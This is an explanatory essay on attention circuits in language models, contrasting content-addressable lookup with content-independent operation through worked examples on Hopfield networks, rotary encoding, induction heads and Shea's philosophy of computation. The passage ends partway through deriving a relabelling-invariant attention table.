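# Content-addressable lookup and content-independent operation in attention circuits

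## What is the difference between finding a thing by its content and treating all contents alike?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. One of its parts, the attention head, fetches information from earlier in a text by comparing a cue with something stored at each earlier position. Computer engineers call this kind of retrieval content-addressable lookup. It finds an item by matching, without needing the item's location.

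Philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word "content" for another purpose, to ask whether an operation is content-independent, meaning that the same procedure runs whichever items it receives. Long addition is content-independent because the steps for 23 + 48 are also the steps for 56 + 17. Remembering that Paris is the capital of France is content-specific, since the step from "France" to "Paris" is right only because of the two items it links.

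Researchers have used both "content-addressable" and "content-independent" to describe one small mechanism, the induction circuit, which lets a language model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. Some philosophers go further and compare part of the circuit to a variable in a computer program. A variable is a representation that can stand for any of a range of items, and a program can assign it a particular one, as when x stands for 3 now and 12 a moment later. Judging that comparison requires keeping the two ideas separate, even though both terms use the word "content".

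### Memory by location and memory by content

Most computer memory is random-access memory (RAM), which returns whatever is stored at the address the processor supplies. Content-addressable memory reverses this, as Manea, Wen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Content-addressable memories as a computing primitive for today's AI and beyond*. The user presents a pattern, the hardware compares it with stored keys, and the result is a match or a similarity score that the system can convert into an address.

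| Location | Name | Extension |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | Okafor | 417 |
| 01 | Lindqvist | 230 |
| 10 | Baptiste | 305 |
| 11 | Okonkwo | 122 |

A search of the directory by location gives the memory an address, such as 10, and the memory returns the row stored there, "Baptiste, 305". The name and number don't affect which row is chosen, so if somebody overwrites the row with a new employee, the same request returns the new employee. A search by content gives the memory the word "Baptiste". The hardware compares it with all the stored names at once, finds one match, and returns either the row's location or the rest of the record, 305. If the office manager sorts the directory alphabetically, a request for "Baptiste" still leads to 305, but a request for row 10 returns Okafor.

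The cue can be incomplete. For example, "Ok", with the remaining letters left open, matches both Okafor and Okonkwo, so the memory needs a rule for choosing between them. Other designs return the closest stored pattern when nothing matches exactly, so, as Manea and colleagues note, this kind of recall can start from noisy or damaged data.

A single lookup can also use both methods, searching by content and then reading by location. Pagiamtzis and Sheikholeslami (2006), in *Content-Addressable Memory (CAM) Circuits and Architectures*, describe the main commercial case, a network router that picks an outgoing port for each packet of data. In their example, a packet arrives with the destination 01101, and the hardware compares it with every row of the routing table at the same time. Each row starts in the matching state, and a single wrong bit eliminates it. Some rows contain "don't care" marks,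 which match either a 0 or a 1, so two rows match. The hardware picks the more specific one and outputs its location, 01. That location is the address for an ordinary RAM containing a list of ports, and the RAM returns port B. Pagiamtzis and Sheikholeslami observe that one can view the match location as a pointer, a representation of where to find something else. Programmers call reaching an item through a pointer indirection.

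### Three senses of "content"

When an engineer says that a memory retrieves by content, "content" means the stored pattern that a cue can match, such as the letters of "Baptiste" or the bits 01101, rather than the pattern's location.

Cognitive scientists often contrast content with structure. O'Reilly, Ranganath and Russin, writing about how the brain copes with new situations, describe systematicity as the application of learned rules to new content, by which they mean information about specific people, places and things. In this usage, content is the identity of the item an operation is working on. The philosopher Nicholas Shea draws a related contrast between two styles of computation in *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, where he calls the content-independent style "non-content-specific".

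Philosophers of mind more often use "content" for meaning. The belief that Marvin is melancholy and the belief that Sam is melancholy differ in content because they are about different people.

A single search can involve a cue, an item's identity and its meaning. When somebody types "Baptiste" into the directory, the letters are the cue. The item's identity makes this a search for that name rather than "Lindqvist". The meaning is the woman on the third floor whom the name refers to. The directory is connected to her only through the letters, which affects how we should understand the phrase "blind to content".

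### Why meaning cannot separate the two

If "blind to content" meant "blind to meaning", then on the classical view of computation the phrase would be true of everything a computer does.

Jerry Fodor, one of the philosophers who did most to develop that view, gave the reason in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology* (1980; reprinted in John Haugeland's *Mind Design*). He argued that computational processes are symbolic, because they operate on representations, and formal, because they do so by way of something like the representations' shapes. A theorist can specify a formal operation without mentioning semantic properties such as truth, reference and meaning. The formality condition is the requirement that mental processes be formal in this way.

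Fodor admitted that the condition is not very clear. Nobody has a complete list of semantic properties, and he left "shape" as a metaphor. His example is clearer than his definition. Terry Winograd had written a program that rearranged toy blocks on request and answered questions about them. The blocks did not exist, but the programmer had set up the machine's memory as if they did. In Fodor's telling, all of the machine's beliefs were false, and this made no difference to how it ran, because its operations had access only to the form of its representations.

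According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, virtually all classical computationalists accept the condition. Most connectionists, who model the mind with neural networks and often doubt that such networks contain anything like syntax, accept a more general version on which computation is insensitive to semantic properties. One objection is that if only form has causal effects, then what a person wants seems to have no more influence on what she does than a car's shadow has on where the shadow will be next. Fodor replied that formal activity implements activity that depends on content. Tyler Burge objects that perceptual psychology identifies perceptual states by the shapes, sizes and colours they represent, and he finds no significant role in it for formal description of Fodor's kind.

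The difference between searching by content and treating all contents alike does not depend on which side of that argument is right. If the formality condition holds, a RAM read, a content search and a memorised step from "France" to "Paris" all operate without regard to meaning, so meaning cannot distinguish them. If Burge is right about perception, a router still searches a table of five-bit strings by their bits. Either way, the claim that a circuit works whatever its content has to be about which items the circuit is handling. If it meant only that the circuit operates without regard to meaning, it would be equally true of a pocket calculator.

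### Why variables matter to theories of mind

Interest in content-independent operations comes from a long dispute between classical and connectionist theories of mind. Classical theories hold that the mind is a computing system broadly like the one Alan Turing described, which stores symbols in memory locations and manipulates them by rules. Connectionists model thought with networks of simple units, in which activation spreads along weighted connections and learning adjusts the weights. The two approaches can be compatible, since an engineer can build a Turing-style machine out of a neural network, and some connectionists want only to explain how the brain implements symbolic processes. Others want to replace symbolic models. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued against this second group in 1988. They said that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and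 that a network either fails to explain this or explains it by implementing a classical symbol system.

Variables are the classical explanation of how a rule can apply to cases that nobody has met before. The rule "if x is taller than y, then y is shorter than x" covers any pair of people, provided that names can be bound to x and y, meaning that each variable is temporarily assigned a particular name. A system that had only memorised links between particular names would need a new link for every new pair. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call variable binding a cornerstone of symbolic computation. They report that transformers can learn it from a synthetic dataset, and that philosophers still disagree over whether such findings amount to a classical architecture.

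*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) compares a standard transformer with three variants, each lacking a design feature that might encourage symbol-like processing. None of the three features was necessary for symbolic mechanisms to emerge.

### What a transformer does with a text

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by predicting the next token. In Millière and Buckner's example, the model might give "be" the highest probability after "To be or not to".

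The model first turns every token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and whatever one layer adds remains available to later layers unless one of them removes it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so different layers can keep different information in separate parts of it, called subspaces. At the position of "sat", for instance, the stream can record in one subspace that the token is "sat" and in another that the previous token was "cat".

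Attention heads move information from one position to another. A head compares the current position's query, a vector that encodes what to look for, with a key at each position so far. It gives more weight to the positions whose keys match better, and copies information from them into the stream at the current position. Elhage and colleagues emphasise that the choice of where to read is completely separable from the choice of what to copy. A model has many heads, and those in the same layer work in parallel.

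### The induction pattern and the puzzle it sets

When a token A appears again in a text, a model that shows the induction pattern gives a higher probability to B, the token that came right after A earlier. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states this as a rule to predict B if the current symbol is A and B came after the previous A. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the rule yields "sat".

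Induction is different from remembering which words usually go together, because it relies on what the present text has already shown. Elhage and colleagues point out that even a transformer without any attention layers can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but that link is content-specific and doesn't help with any other pair. They also gave a small two-layer model a sequence of tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary and repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about which token follows which could not help, yet the heads responsible for induction attended to the right places. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then used this kind of test to define an induction head as one that, on a repeated random sequence, attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one and makes that token a more likely prediction.

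The circuit behind the behaviour is a pair of attention heads in different layers. Its discoverers, Olsson and colleagues, describe it in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They write that induction heads search the context for previous instances of the present token, which is retrieval by content in the engineer's sense. In the next paragraph they add that the rule "applies regardless of what A and B are". Their use of "content" adds to the difficulty, because they also say that the second head attends to tokens by what came before them "rather than their own content".

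Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, say the circuit is non-content-specific in Shea's sense because it stores A for later use, whatever A is. They compare the subspace that holds A to a variable in a classical symbolic program.

To find the earlier A, the induction circuit has to distinguish A from the other tokens in the text, so it seems odd to say that the search works the same way whichever token A is. A router's memory can search by content and still treat all contents alike because engineers put the same comparison circuit into every cell. Nobody designed the induction circuit that way, and its weights came from training on text in which some tokens appear far more often than others.

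## How does an attention head find what it retrieves?

All attention heads run the same calculation and differ only in their learned weights. At each position, a head multiplies the residual stream by three weight matrices to produce a query and a key, which are used for matching, and a value, which is the vector that the position passes on.

### The formula step by step

Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, give the rest of the calculation as three equations. For a query q, with a key k(j) and a value v(j) at each position j:

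score(j) = q · k(j) / √D

weight(j) = exp(score(j)) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions)

output = sum of weight(j) × v(j) over all positions

The first line takes a dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when the vectors point the same way. D is the number of entries in a key, and dividing by its square root keeps the scores moderate when the vectors have many entries. The second line is the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to one. The third line multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. In a language model, "all positions" means the current position and those before it.

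Suppose three positions hold entries from the staff directory: Baptiste at 305, Okafor at 417 and Lindqvist at 230. Real keys have dozens of components, but this example uses two. Baptiste's key is (1, 0), Okafor's is (0.6, 0.8) and Lindqvist's is (0, 1). The query is (1, 0), a request for Baptiste, so the dot products are 1, 0.6 and 0. The table replaces the division by √D with a multiplier, the score scale, and shows the effect of increasing it.

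| Score scale | Weight on Baptiste | Weight on Okafor | Weight on Lindqvist | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 328 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 318 |
| 20 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 | 0.000000002 | 305.04 |

At a scale of 1, the head returns 328, which doesn't match anyone's extension. At a scale of 20, it returns Baptiste's number almost exactly. The softmax turns a difference between two scores into a ratio between two weights, so the gap of 0.4 between Baptiste and Okafor becomes a ratio of 1.5 at a scale of 1 and about 3,000 at a scale of 20. Training can raise the scale by making the query or key weights larger, since doubling the query doubles every score. The same formula can therefore produce anything from a broad average to something very close to a table lookup.

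None of the three equations depends on an entry's position, so shuffling the directory doesn't change the output. The weights must also sum to one, so a head always returns something. A query that matched all three keys equally would get the average of their values, 317.

*CAMformer* (Molom-Ochir, Morris and colleagues, 2025) presents a chip design that uses content-addressable memory to compute attention. Each row of the memory stores one key, reduced to one bit per entry. The hardware broadcasts the query to all rows in a block at once, and the voltage on each row rises with the number of matching bits. The chip keeps the 32 highest scores and uses their indices to fetch the values from ordinary memory. Like the network router, it searches by content first and then reads by location. In simulation, the design was more than ten times as energy-efficient as existing accelerators, with almost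 no loss of accuracy.

### Memories that complete a pattern

Retrieval by similarity is much older than the transformer. A Hopfield network, named after John Hopfield, who described it in 1982, stores patterns and recovers them from damaged or partial cues. Each pattern is a list of +1s and −1s. *Self-Attention Based Semantic Decomposition in Vector Symbolic Architectures* gives the classic rule as follows, where X is the matrix whose columns are the stored patterns and Xᵀ is the same matrix turned on its side:

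new state = sign(X Xᵀ × old state)

Read from right to left, the rule compares the cue with every stored pattern, adds the patterns in proportion to how well they match, and keeps only the sign of each entry in the sum. Suppose the network stores A = (+ + + + + +) and B = (+ + + − − −), and the cue is A with its fifth entry flipped. The cue's dot product is 4 with A and 2 with B. Four copies of A plus two of B give (6, 6, 6, 2, 2, 2). Every entry is positive, so the network recovers A. *On Sparse Modern Hopfield Model* (2023) describes this as a landscape in which each memory is a dip and the state rolls into the nearest one.

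The weakness of the rule is crowding. B still had half as much influence as A in that example, and as the patterns multiply, the unwanted contributions stop cancelling out. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, put the usual capacity at about 0.138 patterns per entry if small errors are acceptable, so a network with a hundred entries holds about fourteen. They proposed a version for continuous-valued patterns with a different rule:

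new state = X softmax(β Xᵀ × old state)

Here β is the score scale. Because the softmax lets the best match dominate, the number of random patterns the network can store grows exponentially with their length. One update is typically enough to retrieve a pattern that is well separated from the others.

The new rule has the form of transformer attention. Ramsauer and colleagues derive attention from it by passing the stored patterns and the state through learned matrices, setting β to 1/√D, and multiplying the result by a value matrix. Retrieval in one step matters because an attention layer corresponds to a single update, whereas a Hopfield network can repeat its update until the state stops changing. The analysis also predicts the range of behaviour in the directory example. Depending on how well separated the patterns are, the network settles on one pattern, an average of a few similar ones,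 or an average of all of them. In trained transformers, Ramsauer and colleagues found that heads in the first layers mostly averaged over everything and heads in higher layers over subsets, so a head can be capable of exact lookup without performing it.

### What separate keys and values add

A Hopfield network returns the stored pattern it matched. That helps when repairing a damaged pattern, but not when looking up a telephone number by name.

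Gershman and colleagues describe the difference as one between two kinds of memory. In an autoassociative memory, such as a Hopfield network, the keys and values are the same vectors. In a heteroassociative memory they are different, so the cue need not resemble the retrieved value. They argue that the separation helps because a good key is easy to tell apart from other keys, while a good value preserves the information that will be needed later. Their example is a book's index, whose alphabetical entries help a reader find a subject but don't contain the book's information about it.

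An attention head computes the key and the value at each position from the same residual stream, but with different matrices. At "sat", for instance, a head can build its key from the record of the previous token, "cat", and its value from "sat" itself, so that a query for "cat" returns "sat".

Gershman and colleagues use some terms differently from computer engineers. They call keys "addresses" and reserve "content addressability" for memories like Hopfield's, which match the query directly against the values. By that definition, most attention heads would not qualify. Engineers would still call matching a query against separate keys content-addressable lookup, as in the directory search for "Baptiste".

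The review's larger proposal is about brains, and it starts from the premise that forgetting is often a failure to find a memory that is still there. The authors suggest that the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, stores keys and that the neocortex stores values. They say it is still an open question how neurons could implement such a system.

Instead of keeping every key and value, a system can store the pairs more compactly by multiplying each key by its value to form a small matrix and adding all these matrices together. It then multiplies the total by the query. This is linear attention, or attention without the softmax. The computation per token doesn't grow with the length of the text, but the sharpening is lost. In the directory example, multiplying every score by 20, or by any other positive number, leaves the influence of the three entries at 1 : 0.6 : 0.

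### Selecting by position with the same formula

So far the keys have described the stored items, but the formula doesn't require this. If the queries and keys carry only information about position, the same calculation retrieves items by position.

Positions can be pictured as hours on a clock face, 30 degrees apart. The key at position j points to hour j, and the query at position i points to hour i − 1. At position 6, the query points to 5, so its dot product with the key at position 5 is 1, while its dot product with the keys at 4 and 6 is 0.87, the cosine of 30 degrees. With a score scale of 50, the head puts over 99 per cent of its weight on position 5. It therefore attends to the previous position, whatever token is there.

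Viewed from outside, a head that returns whatever is at a given position performs location-addressed lookup, but internally it still compares a query with a set of keys. Every attention head does this, and heads differ in what they match. We therefore learn almost nothing about a particular head from knowing that it retrieves by matching, and have to find out what its queries and keys contain.

### Rotary encoding and the two kinds of head

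Many current language models mix the two kinds of information through rotary position encoding, usually shortened to RoPE. Before taking the dot product, the model splits each query and key into pairs of entries, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to its position. For one such plane, with rotation angle θ per position, the contribution to the score between a query at position i and a key at position j is

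(length of query) × (length of key) × cos(φ + (i − j)θ)

where φ is the angle between the two arrows before rotation. The lengths and φ depend on what is in the residual stream, and (i − j)θ depends only on the distance between the positions. A head has many planes, some turning quickly and others very slowly. In a slow plane, distance hardly changes the score, and matching by content survives over long stretches of text. If all the keys in a plane are the same arrow, on the other hand, the stored items make no difference and only distance is left.

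Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, defined this contrast by what happens to a head's scores when the items it can attend to in a text are rearranged. The head behaves positionally if its scores stay in the same places, and symbolically if they move with the items. They proved that a head can do both perfectly only by attending to everything equally, because if a score depends neither on what an item is nor on where it is, every item gets the same score.

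They measured both tendencies in several model families. For Google's Gemma-2, each prompt contained 256 statements of the form "Alice likes the color Red" and ended with a question about one person. They then swapped blocks of the text to see whether attention stayed at the same position or moved with the content. Heads in early layers tended to be positional and heads in late layers symbolic. Slow rotations were associated with symbolic behaviour and moderately fast ones with positional behaviour. But the scores shifted as the question moved from the first statement towards the last, so "positional" and "symbolic" describe how a head behaves on a given input.

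In one of their tasks, which bears directly on induction, the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a symbol and return whatever was attached to it, using the latest occurrence if there were several. They showed that a single head with two rotation angles can do this, but that no simple head that is purely positional or purely symbolic can. In their construction, one angle is zero, so it matches the symbol, and the other is small and favours the more recent match.

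Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, classified heads without running them on any text. The attention score in a rotary model splits into a content term, which is the same at every distance, and a positional term, which changes with distance. Bento's measure, ρ, is the average size of the positional term relative to the content term. In four models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters, heads with lower ρ tended to score higher on a standard test for induction, with rank correlations between −0.55 and −0.74. In every model, the ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 30 per cent for ρ, and in one model they were in the lowest 7 per cent.

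Bento concludes that low ρ is necessary for induction but not sufficient. The correlations show a strong tendency, which is slightly weaker than necessity. Bento also calls the matching done by induction heads "position-invariant", which seems to conflict with the task of finding the latest match. The two may be compatible, since a low ρ is not zero and choosing the latest of several matches may need very little positional information.

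Neither classification establishes whether a head treats all tokens alike, because the tests move items around but don't show what would happen if the items were replaced. A head that attended only to "Paris", wherever it appeared, would count as symbolic under the 2025 definition and could have a ρ of zero, even though it couldn't retrieve any other word.

### Why position is harder over long texts

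Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, trained small transformers on two puzzles with the same structure. In the number puzzle, each number is a jump backward, so "2" means two places back, and the model keeps jumping until it reaches a letter. In the letter puzzle, each token is a pair, and the second letter of one pair matches the first letter of the next pair to visit. The letter puzzle needed only symbolic heads, while the number puzzle needed positional heads for the jumps and symbolic heads to carry the answer through later layers.

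The positional heads worked much like the clock. Their keys pointed in nearly the same direction, and each number token produced a query that the rotation aligned with the keys at the right distance. The token's identity therefore determined how far back the head attended, and the head read from that position.

This method distinguishes positions less well as the text gets longer. If n positions share one circle, neighbours are at most 360/n degrees apart, and the best score can beat the next best by no more than about 2π²/n². That is 0.14 for 12 positions and 0.002 for 100. Eight letters spread evenly around a circle are 45 degrees apart however long the text is, which gives a gap of 0.29 if the rotation is slow enough to ignore. Both methods also become less effective in longer texts because the softmax spreads its weight over more tokens.

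The trained models behaved as this predicts. Accuracy on the letter puzzle stayed above 90 per cent on inputs up to 53 times longer than those in training, while models trained on the number puzzle barely generalised beyond their training length. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off, showed the same difference on one-jump versions of the puzzles. At 100 tokens, all three scored below 10 per cent with numbers and above 65 per cent with letters. Their agreement with the bounds is only suggestive, because the bounds come from constructions with a single plane and a commercial model has many heads and planes to combine.

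### What selection by content buys

In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) determined how much a transformer would lose on a simple retrieval task if its heads could not use content to select where to read. A key is a string of m entries, each +1 or −1, so there are 2^m possible keys. The input lists every key once, each with a value of +1 or −1, and ends with a query that repeats one key. The model has to return that key's value.

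One softmax head can do this with a residual stream only m + 2 entries wide, with m entries for the key, one for the value and one for the answer. The dot product of the query with the right key is m, and it drops by 2 for each entry in which a key differs. If the score scale is half the natural logarithm of 3m, each differing entry divides an item's weight by 3m. With m = 6, there are 64 items. The six that differ in one entry each get 1/18 of the right item's weight, those that differ in two get 1/324, and so on. The 63 wrong items together have only 0.38 times the right item's weight, so the right item determines the sign of the result even if all the others carry the opposite value.

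If the head has to attend uniformly, it collects the same information from the list for every question, so that information must be enough to answer all 2^m possible questions. Altabaa and colleagues proved that a model with D layers and p-bit numbers then needs a width of at least 2^m / (D(p + m)). For m = 20, with four layers and 16-bit numbers, that is about 7,300 entries, compared with 22 for the softmax head.

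Altabaa and colleagues also trained models on the task, for m from 2 to 6. Softmax models were perfect in every run, while the accuracy of uniform-attention models had fallen to about 55 per cent by m = 6, where guessing gives 50. This agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for it, because at m = 6 the bound requires a width of only about three for a one-layer model with 16-bit numbers, and the models that failed were wider. The researchers acknowledge that the uniform models may have failed partly because the task is hard to learn with uniform attention.

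The theorem compares choosing with averaging. It doesn't show that choosing by content is better than choosing by position, because the keys in the proved version always come in the same order, so a position code could replace them. The trained models had to use content, because the experiments shuffled the list and gave the models no position encoding. The paper has a more direct result for induction itself. C-RASP, a small programming language that can combine information across positions only by counting, cannot express even one step of induction once the alphabet has four symbols, but small transformers learned that step from examples.

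*A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz, 2026) compared the two kinds of lookup more directly. A state-space model is an alternative to the transformer that processes a sequence once and compresses it into a fixed-size state. The task was to predict a noisy quantity that depends on an earlier observation. In one version, that observation was always the same number of steps back. In the other, it was the most recent one with a given key, and R different keys arrived in random order.

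The state-space model needed less memory for positional lookup, since it could keep a short window of recent inputs while attention had to retain a growing history. Attention had the advantage when the lookup was by content. A softmax head could pick out one of R items using vectors whose length grows like log R, but the state-space models analysed needed a state that grows nearly in proportion to R, because they have to store every candidate separately in case it needs to be retrieved. In experiments with R between 8 and 128, a transformer needed a width of only 10 to 24, while the width needed by Mamba-2, a widely used state-space model, rose steeply.

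With a fixed number of layers, linear attention failed on the content version at any width. For this task, the head therefore needs to both compare queries with keys and apply the sharpening that turned 328 into 305.

### Replacing the search with an address

Softmax attention is precise, but it has to compare the query with every stored key for each token it produces. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) removes this comparison. The model converts each key into a short list of numbers and keeps only their signs. The list (+0.9, −0.4, +0.7) becomes 101, which is 5 in binary, so the model writes the key's value into cell 5 of a table. A query whose numbers have the same signs also gives 5, so the model reads from cell 5. This works like a hash table, except that the model learns how to compute the address during training.

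Dennis and colleagues at the company i14 tested how well the design remembered between 8 and 512 pairs of arbitrary words. Direct access and softmax attention were both perfect at every size, while linear attention fell to 34 per cent accuracy at 512 pairs. At that size, the lookup took 1,694 arithmetic operations per token with direct access and about 2.1 million with softmax attention.

The table, however, doubles in size with each extra sign. Training still compares queries with all the stored keys, and in one timing a training step took five times as long as with softmax. The final lookup also can't retrieve near matches, because a query that differs from its key in one sign goes to a different cell. The tests used one-layer models and a single random seed. Their input already joined each pair of neighbouring words at one position, which is the work a previous-token head does in the induction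 circuit.

By the definitions used for computer memory, this is location-addressed lookup, because the model never compares the cue with anything stored. But the user still supplies a word and gets back its partner, as with a search. Both methods gave perfect answers on the 512-pair test, so it was impossible to tell from the answers alone which one a model was using.

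## When is an operation blind to content?

A head that attends only to "Paris" looks up tokens by content but isn't blind to content, so blindness to content needs a separate account. Philosophers have mostly used Shea's account, which concerns why a computational step gives the right result.

### Why a step is right

Shea begins with the idea that a useful step is faithful to content. In the simplest case, this means that if the inputs are true, the output is true or likely to be. A step is content-specific if it is faithful only because of the particular contents at its input and output.

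Suppose a network learns to label some pictures "train" and others "cherry". The step from certain pictures to "train" is reliable because those pictures tend to show trains, and it doesn't help identify pictures of cherries. People make a similar step when they infer "Fido barks" directly from "Fido is a dog", which doesn't help them work out whether parrots fly.

Shea contrasts this with a short syllogism: all sparrows fly, Abe is a sparrow, therefore Abe flies. The inference works equally well for robins. Anyone who can make it for sparrows can also conclude that Oleg is skittish, given that all meerkats are skittish and Oleg is a meerkat.

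A thinker can reach the same conclusion by either kind of step. If she recalls that dogs bark and applies this to Fido, her reasoning has the form of the sparrow syllogism. Shea (2024), in *Concepts at the Interface*, describes a reading experiment by Lea, Mulligan and Walton that separates the two routes. Readers learned that Nathan, the best man, could not give his speech if he arrived after the food, and later that he arrived halfway through the meal. When a later sentence praised his speech, they slowed down only if they had read the rule recently or a cue had reminded them of it. But readers were puzzled without any stated rule when a porcelain vase was still intact after somebody had thrown it at a wall.

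### Content-independence without variables

An operation that treats all contents alike might seem to need variables, but Shea argues that it doesn't. The sparrow syllogism is about sparrows, flying and Abe from beginning to end. He compares it with a piece of algebra:

(x − 1)² ≡ x² − 2x + 1, therefore 2x ≡ x² + 1 − (x − 1)²

Here x does not stand for a particular number at any point in the reasoning. Both inferences are content-independent, but only the algebraic one uses a variable.

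A critic could reply that the syllogism must follow a stored rule, "all F are G, a is F, therefore a is G", and that this rule contains variables. Shea accepts that a mind could work this way. But a system can also conform to the rule without storing it, and then the variables appear only in the theorist's description.

Variables don't guarantee content-independence. A mental mechanism for detecting cheats might store a rule whose variables range only over people and social exchanges, and that rule might be correct only for that subject. Showing that a circuit is content-independent also doesn't show that it contains a variable.

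### A memory that searches and is still blind

Shea's main case is a type of system that learns to play video games using an episodic memory. It stores a compressed version of each new screen along with the total reward that followed. To estimate the reward that will follow a new screen, the system compares that screen with every stored one and averages the rewards of the most similar ones, giving closer matches more weight. If one stored screen has a similarity of 0.9 and led to a reward of 10, and another has a similarity of 0.3 and led to a reward of 2, the estimate is (0.9 × 10 + 0.3 × 2) / 1.2 = 8.

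This is content-addressable lookup, with the stored screens as keys and the rewards as values. Shea nevertheless counts it as content-independent because the system compares the current screen with every stored episode in the same way, whatever the screen shows. The screen's content affects which memories score highly, but not how the system scores them.

Shea reserves "content-addressable memory" for systems that retrieve only the relevant memories, as the hippocampus seems to do. The game-playing system has to examine all its memories, so it doesn't qualify. In the engineers' sense, both are content-addressable, but they differ in how much work the search takes.

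The system still depends partly on its subject matter. A neural network compresses the screens and learns from rewards which differences between them matter. Averaging also works well only if similar screens tend to lead to similar rewards, which would not be true of a game in which a single pixel determined the reward.

In his later book, Shea treats the distinction as a matter of degree, as does *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (2024). He also renames content-independent steps "content-general" and defines them more strictly. Whether a content-general step is faithful depends at most on the content of broadly logical terms, such as "all", "and" and "if". Inferring that the next member of a kind will resemble those already observed is less general than a syllogism, because it works for most ordinary properties but not for some contrived ones.

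### Does every network run the same arithmetic?

One could object that the distinction is trivial because every neural network is content-independent in the sense that it performs the same operations on any input. It multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function, whether the picture shows a train or a cherry.

Shea replies that this describes the network at the wrong level. Its individual units and the silicon they run on do follow common principles, and the computer simulating it even uses variables. But engineers trained the network to turn one pattern of activity across a layer into another, and these patterns are what represent trains and cherries. At that level, knowing the right response to one input helps little in predicting the right response to another.

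A clerk with a printed table of capitals follows the same routine for every country, finding its name on the left and reading out the name on the right. But the clerk can go from "France" to "Paris" only because the table contains that row. Similarly, every attention head uses the same three equations, but its learned weights can contain links between particular tokens.

One worry about this reply is that theorists could choose whichever level gives the answer they want. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, discusses a related worry, that a wall or a bucket of water could count as performing any computation if we were free to assign contents to its physical states. He requires that the states make a causal difference to how the system runs and have a relation to the world that the system could exploit, and he uses the task the system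 performs to narrow the choice further. He says this is not yet a full theory. Language models are an easier case because they have a fixed vocabulary and are trained to predict tokens from it, so we can ask exactly what happens when the tokens change and the weights stay the same.

### The relabelling test

A relabelling, written π, gives every token in the vocabulary a new name from the same vocabulary, and no two tokens get the same name. An operation f passes the test if, for every text and every π,

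f(π(text)) = π(f(text))

An operation is blind to content when relabelling the input tokens relabels the output in the same way. If the output contains no tokens, as with a count or a set of attention weights, it must stay the same.

The induction rule continues "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" with "sat". If we swap "cat" with "seven" and "sat" with "Paris", the text becomes "The seven Paris on the mat. The seven", and the rule gives "Paris", as the test requires. A memorised step from "France" to "Paris" fails the test, because swapping "France" with "Japan" should leave the answer as "Paris", but a model that has memorised capitals answers "Tokyo".

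The result depends on where the facts are stored. If the text includes a list of capitals, the swap changes both the list and the question, so an operation that reads the answer from the list can pass. The swap does not change facts stored in the weights.

The texts "cat sat cat" and "dog ran dog" are relabellings of each other, so an operation that passes for every relabelling can respond only to the pattern of repeats and the positions where they occur. It must also give all tokens absent from the text the same probability, because swapping two of them leaves the text unchanged.

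Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) applied this kind of requirement to a whole model in *Lexinvariant Language Models*. Their models should give a text the same probability after any relabelling of its symbols, so a model that reads letters should assign the same probability to "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke". They gave each symbol a new random vector in every training text, which prevented training from storing anything about a particular symbol in the weights.

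A model trained this way on single characters still predicted text fairly well. After 511 characters, its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options it was choosing between, was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for a standard model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed much more slowly because most tokens had not yet appeared.

A language model's accuracy can depend on the content of a list even in tasks where content shouldn't matter. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models from 2024 and 2025 to count the items in lists of cities, chemicals, people's names, addresses, phone numbers or emojis. Accuracy on the easiest category was 41 percentage points higher than on the hardest for OpenAI's o3, but only 6 points higher for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.

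Giving the lists the same number of tokens did not remove the differences, and putting tags around each item did not change them for o3. Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models only approximate algorithms. The results do show that counting in these models was not content-independent, but they don't identify which internal step was responsible, and individual heads could still pass the test even if the whole model fails it.

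### What the test allows a head to do

For a single attention head, we can work out exactly what passing requires. Suppose the head reads each of the V tokens in the vocabulary as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. Leaving position aside, its query and key matrices combine into one table, M. The entry M(i, j) is the score when the query comes from token i and the key from token j. If relabelling is to leave the scores unchanged, then for every π,

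M(π(i), π(j)) = M(i, j)

Take the diagonal first, where a token meets itself. Swapping tokens i and k turns M(i, i) into M(k, k), so all the diagonal entries must be equal. Away from the diagonal, some relabelling turns any pair of different tokens into any other such pair, so those entries must all be equal too. If we call the off-diagonal number b and the diagonal number a + b, a vocabulary of three tokens has this table:

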